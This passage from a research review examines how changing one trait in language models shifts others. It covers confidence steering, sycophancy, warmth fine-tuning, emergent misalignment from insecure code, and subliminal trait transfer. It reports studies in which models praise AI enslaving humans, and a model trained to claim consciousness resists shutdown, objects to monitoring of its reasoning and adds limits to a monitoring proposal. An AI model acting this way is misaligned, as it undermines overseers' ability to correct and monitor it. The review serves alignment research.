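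A warning in the prompt, without any training, made GPT-4o skip questions, which cut its wrong answers by 23 points and its correct answers by 34. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have got about 60% of the skipped questions right, compared with 69% of those it answered, so most of its abstentions were needless. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and in medicine it may be much worse.

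In the third stage, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. For the steering direction, they used the difference between its average activations on 25 questions it had answered correctly with confidence and 25 it had answered correctly without confidence. They then tested the direction on 500 other questions. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

| | Strongest push toward low confidence | Strongest push toward high confidence |
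|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 14% | 43% |

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. From the most cautious steering to the most confident, correct answers rose by 30 percentage points and wrong answers by 29. The additional answers were right about half the time, which is better than guessing among four options but less accurate than the answers Gemma gave when steered toward caution.

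Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the four real options, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. They conclude that confidence causes the model to answer or abstain. The 67% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because their measure of the shift in confidence includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any of the four options. Their measure is therefore close to a measure of the outcome itself.

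The steering direction may also mix confidence with a general readiness to answer, because the researchers ranked questions by how far the best option's probability exceeded that of abstaining. A direction made from questions without an option to abstain would have separated the two better.

In the last stage, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds led to more abstentions, and confidence from the first stage still predicted which questions GPT-4o skipped, about as strongly as the threshold did. A developer can therefore change how often a model abstains without changing its confidence, but the control is imprecise. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the instruction until the researchers reworded it.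 They left out Llama 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions in the second stage, so the results may not apply to models that rarely abstain.

### Sounding surer without being right more often

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence in words. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 with internal confidence, and both measures separately predicted abstention. Changing one kind of confidence may therefore have little effect on the other.

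Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured each model's accuracy on each problem over 50 attempts, then found the direction in its activations that best predicted that accuracy. They found another direction that predicted the confidence the model stated. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

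To steer stated confidence, they gave the models the same questions with 11 different instructions, which ranged from very doubtful to very sure. They averaged the activations behind high and low ratings and took the difference within each question, so the difficulty of the question canceled out. On mathematics problems, the average confidence changed as follows:

| Model | Strongest push down | No steering | Strongest push up |
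|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 65% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 66% | 93% |

In these runs, the models rated their chance of solving a problem but did not try to solve it. Accuracy came from separate runs without steering, so steering could not change it. The experiment shows that a developer can make a model sound much more confident while its ability stays the same. Whether this harms calibration depends on how confident the model was to begin with, since a model that understates its ability would at first become better calibrated.

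Miao and Ungar used the same direction to improve calibration. They used the model's activations to estimate how likely the model was to answer each question correctly, then chose the steering strength that would make its stated confidence match. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen.

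The separation did not hold when a model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same answer, and stronger steering toward a different stated confidence then reduced accuracy more. Miao and Ungar connect this to a change in the activations. In Qwen, the activation difference between high and low confidence had a cosine of up to +0.26 with the difference between high and low accuracy when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem. Alternatively, the steering may have disrupted the calculation, because it continued while the model worked through the problem. Steering equally hard in a random direction would help distinguish these explanations.

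Neither team scored sycophancy, lying or refusals of harmful requests. Raising stated confidence arguably makes a model less honest, because if its activations indicate a 50% chance of success and it outputs 90%, the output doesn't match its own estimate. But an activation direction that predicts accuracy may only reflect how hard a question is, and the model may not use that information as a belief. The MASK benchmark would not count the exaggeration as a lie unless the model gave a lower figure when asked neutrally.

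### Training for sycophancy and measuring calibration

Sahoo (2026) ran the reverse experiment in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarding sycophancy and measuring calibration. Sahoo used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers. The model gained 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting and gained 0.2 for hedging. It could gain up to another 0.5 for sounding certain, so the reward encouraged stated confidence as well as sycophancy. As a control, Sahoo trained a second copy on correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions. Sahoo then tested the original model and both trained copies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen option as the measure of confidence.

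| Version | Calibration error (points) | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.7 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 9.9 | 8.1 to 13.0 | 53.9% |
| Trained for sycophancy | 10.3 | 8.2 to 13.5 | 54.9% |

The difference of 0.6 points between the first and last versions is not statistically significant (p = 0.38), although the paper's title includes the word "collapse". The difference is about a quarter of the margin of error, so a test of this size could not have detected an effect this small. The result does make a large deterioration unlikely for this model and this amount of training.

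The training may also have been too weak. Before training began, Qwen corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that earlier training had made it resistant. Sahoo infers from a rising training loss that the model changed, but the loss doesn't show how sycophantic it became. Without a measured change in the target trait, nobody can calculate how large a side effect is relative to that change.

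Sahoo also corrected each model's probabilities with a formula fitted to 200 of the questions. This left an error of 4.2 points in the sycophantic model and 3.7 in the control. Sahoo sees the gap as damage that the correction could not repair, but the original model, which had no extra training, still had an error of 6.0 points after the same correction.

*Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, an older experiment from 2023 on the base model Llama-2-7b, found a clearer link between sycophancy and truthfulness. The steering direction came from 5,000 pairs of answers, one agreeing with a user's opinion and one disagreeing. Adding the direction lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and subtracting it raised the score. The published examples suggest that steering also changed how confident the model sounded. With the direction added,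 the model said "of course" when it claimed that fortune cookies came from China and that Mozart composed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". With the direction subtracted, it called the origin of fortune cookies "a bit of a mystery".

These are selected examples, and nobody scored the answers for confidence. A reader of the original post pointed out that many TruthfulQA questions have two obvious answers, the popular one and the true one, so even an unrelated direction might switch the model between them. The experiment did not test a random direction for comparison.

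### How later training changes calibration

Developers unintentionally change a model's confidence when they turn it from a base model into a chatbot. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarize earlier findings that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. Their main example is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4.

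They give three possible reasons. Chatbots are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when a user supplies it. Training on human feedback can also make a model more sycophantic, so that it adjusts its confidence to agree with the user. Finally, most tests give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Developers who train models to do well on these tests therefore encourage confident guessing. If tests deducted a point for wrong answers, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so abstaining would be better.

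Miao and Ungar's results are partly consistent with this. Before steering, the chat versions of Llama and Qwen had an average stated confidence of about 88%, well above their base versions, but Mistral showed no clear rise. The exact levels can vary widely between sets of runs. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Llama's base version had an average stated confidence of 49% in one set of unsteered runs and 19% in another.

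There is little public evidence about newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The harm they describe may have grown or shrunk since GPT-4.

Sycophancy seems to arise at a different stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows three open models through every major stage of training, using three tests of sycophancy. Sycophancy was usually well established before the models were trained on human preferences. Preference training increased it in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. If preference training damages calibration but often does not increase sycophancy, the two traits are unlikely to share a single cause. This comparison is loose, however, because different researchers measured the traits in different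 models.

### Less sycophancy, fewer accepted corrections

Developers usually want less sycophancy, but a model that gives in less often to baseless objections may also reject good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the two behaviors separately. If a model's first answer was correct, the user named a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" If its first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note that supported the right one.

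Before any intervention, the four models gave up a correct answer in 17% to 74% of cases and accepted the evidence in 54% to 64%, averaged over four sets of questions. They accepted the same note less often, in 40% to 56% of cases, when it appeared as the user's own opinion.

The researchers trained the models on pairs of answers to make them more likely to keep a correct answer under pressure. This worked on all four sets of questions for three of the models. In 9 of those 12 cases, the models also accepted at least one of the two forms of evidence less often. The largest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking test, where the rate of giving in to pressure fell by 33 points and the rate of accepting evidence fell by 54. A test that measured only resistance to pressure would have scored this increased stubbornness as a success.

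In five of the nine cases, acceptance of evidence fell by more than 10 points, but in the other four the largest fall was only 1 to 5 points. The trade-off is common but not inevitable, since on questions about obscure people and works, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure 42 points less often and accepted evidence about 10 points more often.

Unlike the other three models, Qwen3-8B gave in to pressure more often after the training, by 5 to 17 points. It had given in least often at the start. Training Llama-3.1-8B, one of the other three, only to accept evidence could have the reverse side effect. On algebra problems, the model then accepted evidence 15 points more often but also gave in to baseless pressure 12 points more often.

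A simple explanation is that the training changed how readily a model revises any answer, whatever the reason. That would resemble a rise in confidence, but Ma and colleagues did not measure confidence. They also used only notes that supported the correct answer. Real users provide a mix of good and false evidence, so a model talking to them might benefit more from being slow to change its answers.

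### Training five models to be warm

For warmth, the most detailed evidence comes from Ibrahim and colleagues. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to sound warmer while keeping its meaning and factual accuracy. The conversations were split equally among factual, creative, technical and advice questions, refusals, and other exchanges. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

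The researchers used GPT-2, a small language model, to score warmth by calculating how much more probable a reply was after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer. Most of the increase in warmth came in the first two passes through the data, so the researchers tested the models at that point. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded their answers against an answer key.

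| Test | Rise in error rate after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. Their summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the typical effect on a plain question.

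The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a public summary of the research, gives an example in which a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he died in his Berlin bunker. The warm model invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history together" and presented the escape as something many people believe, with support from declassified documents.

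Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their scores in mathematics and general knowledge were also similar, except that Llama-8b's general-knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. A developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed most of the harm.

### Sad users and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues asked the questions again with an added sentence about the user's mood, the user's relationship to the chatbot or the importance of the answer. In other versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the original models.

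| What the user adds | Extra errors in warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference toward the chatbot | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness did not significantly change the gap, so the effect of sadness is not a general reaction to emotion. It fits the idea that the warm models had learned to comfort people, which can conflict with correcting them.

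The figures for false beliefs include errors that the warm models would have made anyway. In the comparison that produced the 12.1-point gap, the gap on plain questions was already 6.8 points. The false belief and the emotion together therefore added about 5 points, and the rest reflects lower accuracy in general. Warmth training did increase sycophancy, but by less than the full 12.1 points.

### Warmth or the warm examples

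Any fine-tuning can change a model, as the drift in the 24-trait experiments showed. To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Cold training changed error rates by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and 79% of the differences were statistically significant. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect of warmth only from 7.4 to 7.0 points, so shorter answers were not the main cause.

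The University of Oxford's summary concludes that warmth itself causes the errors. The researchers write only that changes related to warmth "probably" drive them, because the warm and cold replies may differ in other ways. The researchers also trained the cold version of GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one, because higher rates made it unstable. Cold rewrites also change the training data, so if direct, concise examples help a model to be accurate, they could hide damage that the same conversations would do in their original form.

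*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison. The researchers collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on either the original replies or warm versions. The table averages their published results over the three models.

| Measure | Change with original replies (points) | Change with warm replies (points) |
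|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on common misconceptions | −7 | −6 |
| Accuracy on trivia | −7 | −7 |
| Accuracy on medical questions | −5 | −5 |
| Honesty (MASK) | −3 | +5 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | −1 | −3 |

Training on the original replies harmed accuracy as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the conversations, which are long, informal and very different from short factual tests. The averages for honesty combine very different results. Qwen3-8B became about twice as honest by this measure after training on either kind of reply, while the other two models became less honest.

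This is a serious objection to the warmth result for accuracy on plain questions, but it applies mainly to small models. Ibrahim and colleagues used their cold controls on larger models, with a tenth as many conversations, and found that the conversations themselves did little damage. Both findings can be correct if any fine-tuning harms small models more. Neither team trained a large model on the original replies, which would be the most direct way to settle the question.

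Shi and colleagues' experiment is a poor test of sycophancy. Their models gave the sycophantic answer to about 95% of the questions before any training, so warmth could hardly make them worse. Shi and colleagues also did not add false beliefs to factual questions, which is where Ibrahim and colleagues found some of the largest effects. In a later test, they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks. These lowered the original models' accuracy on trivia by 4 points and the warm models' accuracy by 5 points in one case and 1 in the other, so they found no sign that emotional users affect warm models more.

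Another of their experiments supports a link between warmth and dishonesty. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, with either warm replies throughout or a tone that suited each task, such as firm replies to users who wanted agreement. Warm training barely changed accuracy on trivia, medicine or misconceptions. Honesty nevertheless fell in all three models:

| Model | Honesty before | After warm training | After training with suitable tones |
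|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The honesty test has only 125 questions, so a change of less than about 12 points in one model could be due to chance. Llama's score fell by much more than that, and the other two models' scores also fell. Since accuracy held steady, the warm models apparently retained the facts but contradicted them more often under pressure. This experiment had no version with unaltered replies, so it only compares the effect of warm replies with that of replies in suitable tones.

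Prompting a model to be warm provides separate evidence, because it involves no training data that could differ from the tests. Ibrahim and colleagues found that asking for warmth in the system prompt had effects similar to those of training, but smaller and less consistent. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b. With the same kind of prompt, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the prompt raised accuracy in mathematics from 39% to 65%, while accuracy in medical reasoning halved. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long, detailed prompt helped the model reason about mathematics, which means that a prompt for warmth can also change more than warmth.

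Reinforcement learning seems to have similar effects, but the evidence is limited to a single run on one small model. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the model for empathy, it became less honest, recalled fewer facts and gave slightly more sycophantic answers.

Warmth is harder to separate from the content of the warm examples. Ibrahim and colleagues count validating language as part of warmth, along with empathy, informal wording and words such as "we". Validating a user is close to agreeing with them, so some of the extra sycophancy may already have been in the training examples. They checked 50 rewritten replies against the originals, but small changes, such as a softer correction, could teach a model to agree more even if every fact stayed the same. Training on warm examples in which the chatbot firmly disagrees would test whether warmth increases sycophancy without the validation.

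Warmth training probably makes models agree more with false beliefs, and it may make them less honest. The evidence that it reduces accuracy on ordinary questions is weaker, especially for small models, because training on the same conversations without added warmth can reduce accuracy just as much. Refusals of harmful requests seem largely unaffected. The table compares these effects with those of changing confidence and sycophancy.

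| Trait pushed | Method | Trait measured | Direction | Size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence, up | Steering | Abstention | Down | From 66.5% to 7.0% between the extremes | Moderate: large effect in one model, but the direction may include readiness to answer |
| Internal confidence, up | Steering | Wrong answers | Up | From 14% to 43% of all questions | Moderate, for the same reason |
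| Stated confidence, up or down | Steering | Calibration | Better or worse, depending on the starting point | Error cut from 15–36 points to 3–11 when matched to each question | Moderate: three small models |
| Stated confidence, up | Steering while solving a problem | Accuracy | Down | Larger with stronger steering | Weak: steering may disrupt reasoning in general |
| Sycophancy, up | Reinforcement learning | Calibration | Slightly worse | 0.6 points | Inconclusive: not statistically significant |
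| Sycophancy, up | Steering | Truthfulness | Down | Visible on 200 questions | Weak: one old base model, no random direction |
| Sycophancy, down | Training on pairs of answers | Acceptance of valid evidence | Usually down | Falls of 1 to 54 points in 9 of 12 cases | Moderate: three small models, varies by subject |
| Warmth, up | Fine-tuning | Errors on plain questions | Up | 7.4 points | Moderate in large models, weak in small ones |
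| Warmth, up | Fine-tuning | Errors when the user states a false belief | Up | 11 points, part of which is lower accuracy in general | Moderate: five models, but examples included validation |
| Warmth, up | Fine-tuning on examples like the tests | Honesty | Down | 9 to 23 points | Weak to moderate: three small models, 125 questions |
| Warmth, up | Fine-tuning | Refusal of harmful requests | Little change | Within 6 points in small models | Moderate: two research teams agree |
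| Warmth, up | System prompt | Accuracy | Usually down | Up to 14 points with false beliefs | Moderate: varies by model and task |

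## Why traits move together in trained models

Training a model to be warm can make it agree with more false beliefs, and training it to claim sentience can make it object to being shut down. To prevent such side effects, developers need to know what causes them, because a remedy for one cause may not work on another. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which lead to different predictions.

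| Explanation | Why trait B moves with trait A | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | Both traits depend on the same internal features, or on features that overlap | The side effect survives changes to the examples but disappears if researchers suppress the feature |
| Shared examples | The training answers that show A also show B | Adding examples that show A without B removes the side effect |
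| Shared character | The training answers suggest a kind of speaker who would also show B | The same answers have a different side effect if the prompt gives an innocent reason for them |

The explanations can overlap, and a single side effect may have several causes.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The most closely studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that consisted only of code with an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests.

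The fine-tuned GPT-4o also began to claim that AI should enslave humans, praise Nazi ideology and give dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a judge model rated 20% of its answers as misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers selected these questions, so the figures don't show how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

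Three control experiments help to narrow down the cause:

- Training on secure code did not produce similar behavior, so fine-tuning on code is not enough.
- Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it comply, but did not make it broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.
- Training on the same insecure code did not cause similar misalignment if the user had asked for it, for example for teaching purposes.

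The last control is the most informative because the answers were identical. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content.

### Shared features

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to some property of the text, such as sarcasm. Models appear to store many more features than their activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. In two dimensions, only two directions can be perpendicular. Three features can fit if they point 120 degrees apart, but any two then have a cosine of −0.5, so adding one unit of one feature lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each. This interference is much weaker in larger spaces. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so a large side effect would require features that lie unusually close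 together.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes Minegishi and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment. In their account, features that occur together in the pre-training text end up close together, and a training step that strengthens one also strengthens its neighbors.

A simpler possibility is that several behaviors depend on one feature, as one gene affects several traits in pleiotropy. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) compared a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning. It found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled emergent misalignment more strongly than any other and could predict which models would show it.

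*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four models with public weights. Training on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of answers, and steering in the other direction returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

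These features probably help cause misalignment even without steering, because they grew stronger during the training that caused it and suppressing them removed most of it. This is stronger evidence than many steering experiments provide, since those show only that a direction can produce a behavior. The link between sarcasm and misalignment that appeared when researchers trained models to adopt different characters may have the same source.

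There is therefore good evidence that one feature can affect many behaviors in full-size models. It is still a hypothesis that side effects arise because separate features are packed too closely. In the steering experiments on refusal, overlap between directions was a poor guide to the size of side effects. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) relies only on overlap. It found that the direction for sycophancy was closest to the one for extraversion in models with up to 3 billion parameters, but the researchers had not yet tested whether steering extraversion changes sycophancy.

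### Shared training examples

Traits can also move together because the training data pairs them. This resembles linkage disequilibrium in genetics, where variants of different genes occur together more often than expected by chance. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several odd behaviors of Tülu 3 to its public fine-tuning data.

Tülu 3's training data includes about 11,000 prompts meant to make the model less sycophantic by teaching it to reject false premises. About 250 of them, fewer than one in 3,000 of all the training examples, ask about inventions. One asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the sample answer is that he did not. After training, the model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It had learned to respond to the wording of the question, which always appeared with a false claim in those examples.

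The researchers then retrained models on altered data. Removing the invention examples made the models reject fewer true claims, and so did adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Breaking the association reduced the side effect without losing the target behavior, as this explanation predicts. Removing the rest of the anti-sycophancy data also made the models less likely to contradict true claims, so part of the side effect came from a broader tendency to disagree.

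Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that accompanies 93% of such problems in its fine-tuning data. In another test, models trained on the same problems without the phrase never used it, which rules out pre-training as the source.

These associations do not reliably fade with more training. Murray and colleagues measured several of them after fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. Some grew stronger and others weaker, with no predictable pattern, but they generally did not disappear. They also appeared in all three sizes of the model, from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

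These side effects depend heavily on the form of the prompt. Tülu 3 rejected true inventions less often when other text came before the question, even when that text was ten more examples of rejection. A developer could therefore overestimate such a side effect by testing only short questions, or miss it by testing only long conversations.

### Requesting a trait to keep the model from learning it

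A developer can sometimes separate two traits without changing any of the training answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. The model then replied to unrelated English prompts in Spanish and in capitals.

In another run, the researchers added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. When tested without this prompt, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. When the training prompt was an instruction to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. In both cases, it mainly learned the trait that was not in the prompt.

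The reason may be that training changes a model most when the answer is unexpected. When the model chooses between two languages, fine-tuning pushes up the log-odds of Spanish with strength 1 − p, where p is the current probability of Spanish. Without the prompt, p might be 0.01 and the push 0.99. If the prompt raises p to 0.99, the push falls to 0.01. The prompt doesn't make the capitals any more expected, so the model still learns them.

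Tan and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the prompt matters. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers, using these sentences as prompts. "You are Bob" prevented the model from learning to answer in Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

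This complicates the explanation from shared examples. Every answer was still in Spanish and in capitals, so a model doesn't always learn both traits when they appear together in the answers. What it learns also depends on whether the prompt already accounts for one of them.

The separation was incomplete. In GPT-4.1, but not in Qwen, the request for Spanish also made the model learn capitals less well. Models can still show the requested trait under other prompts, which suggests that they learned to produce it in certain contexts. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

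### Shared character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a more general explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict text written by many kinds of people, a model has to learn how different characters talk and behave. In their view, later training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. To predict the side effects of a training example, a developer should ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt.

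A simple calculation shows how training on flawed code could also make a model give harmful advice. Suppose the model initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious and 99% to it being careful. A malicious coder inserts a security flaw in 50% of programs and a careful one in 1%, so a flawed program is 50 times as likely to come from the malicious coder. Training on one flawed program raises the probability of a malicious Assistant from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If malicious characters give harmful advice half the time and careful ones never do, the first program alone raises the rate of harmful advice from 0.5% to 17%, although it contains no advice. But if the user asked for flawed code, both characters would supply it, and the probability of a malicious Assistant would stay at 1%.

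This matches the control experiment in which users requested the insecure code. It also fits a result from Tan and colleagues, who trained models on insecure code, on answers that cheat at tasks, and on statements of unpopular taste, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three produced some emergent misalignment, even though liking such solos is harmless. Training on statements of popular taste did not produce emergent misalignment.

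Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow task. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt that described the hidden flaws also reduced misalignment, but a similar prompt that left them out did not.

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. Features that respond to people's flattery in ordinary text make the Assistant sycophantic when researchers add them to its activations. The model therefore seems to use the same features to represent sycophancy in the Assistant and in other characters. However, Marks and colleagues note that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

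They think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates probabilities in this way, and they are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains. If the calculation above were literally correct, training on 6,000 flawed programs would make a malicious Assistant almost certain, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 20% of the test questions. The Assistant could have become a character who usually behaves well, but the theory does not predict this. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) makes the similar point that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be.

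### Models that claim to be conscious

Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness Cluster*, tested how training a model to make one claim about itself affects its other opinions. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short examples in which it claims to be conscious and to have feelings, while still identifying as an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that the examples did not mention.

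The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It asked for persistent memory and more autonomy, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and claimed to deserve moral consideration. When the researchers asked it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI systems' reasoning, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring. It showed no clear change in its attitude toward adversarial safety testing or in any wish for a body. It remained helpful, and the researchers did not see it sabotage any tasks.

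Several comparisons help to interpret this:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 trained to claim to be a toaster | No significant difference from the original, according to Chua |
| GPT-4.1 trained to claim to be a conscious human | Somewhat different preferences from the conscious AI |
| GPT-4.1 told in a prompt to act as if conscious | Changes generally in the same directions, but much larger |
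| Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on the same examples | Changes in the same directions, but smaller |

The toaster result makes it unlikely that just any strange claim about itself would have the same effect on the model. The prompted version is even more informative because it had seen none of the 600 examples, so the link between claiming consciousness and wanting to survive must already have existed in GPT-4.1. In the experiments on 24 traits, training for claims of sentience also increased self-preservation, which is independent evidence of the same link.

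This fits the character explanation, but human writing also often connects consciousness with rights and survival. A model could have learned to associate these topics without representing a character who is conscious and wants rights and survival. The study also mostly measures models' stated preferences, which may not predict their behavior.

*When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) used reinforcement learning to make five small models express feelings and a sense of self. It compared each model with a copy trained in the opposite direction, so that general damage from training would cancel out. The models that expressed feelings were better at resisting sycophantic pressure but less accurate on a test of common misconceptions. The character explanation can account for these results after the fact, since people have opinions of their own and also believe popular myths. But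 it could also have explained an increase in sycophancy, since people flatter each other. The accuracy of a forecast based on character therefore depends on correctly guessing which character the model will adopt.

### Comparing the explanations

Researchers have offered two competing explanations for an error by Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025. Asked "Is 2+5=7?", it wrongly answered no in all 20 trials run by Murray and colleagues. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model represents the Assistant as someone who says no to such questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. Murray and colleagues instead suspect accidental patterns in the training data, though they could not check because the data is not public. The effect of wording supports their explanation, because Haiku never said no when asked just "2+5=7?", and removing one word would hardly make a person less wary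 of trick questions.

Emergent misalignment was also stronger when Betley and colleagues asked for answers in a format that resembled the training data, such as Python code. A change of character alone would not obviously produce this pattern. Betley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. If the character explanation were right, misalignment would arguably appear at a lower share, because someone who sabotages half of their programs is not trustworthy.

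Other evidence suggests that the character behind the training answers matters more than their content. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an experiment that compared training on answers from a particular character with training on answers that were merely wrong. The character's answers caused stronger misalignment that carried over to more situations. However, the experiment did not intervene on the model's internal features, so it can't show how the change happened.

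Removing the visible association from the training data doesn't always remove the side effect. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, and trained a second model on the lists. This training could still make the second model misaligned.

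Hidden transfer of a trait from one model to another works reliably only when both started from the same weights, according to Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. This suggests that the shared weights cause the transfer. A character inferred from the text is an unlikely cause, because any capable model should be able to make the same inference. Even with shared weights, the size of the effect is hard to predict. When Yanagisawa and colleagues transferred a preference for an animal through lists of numbers, the average probability of naming that animal rose by 9.1 percentage points in one model and fell by 0.2 in another.

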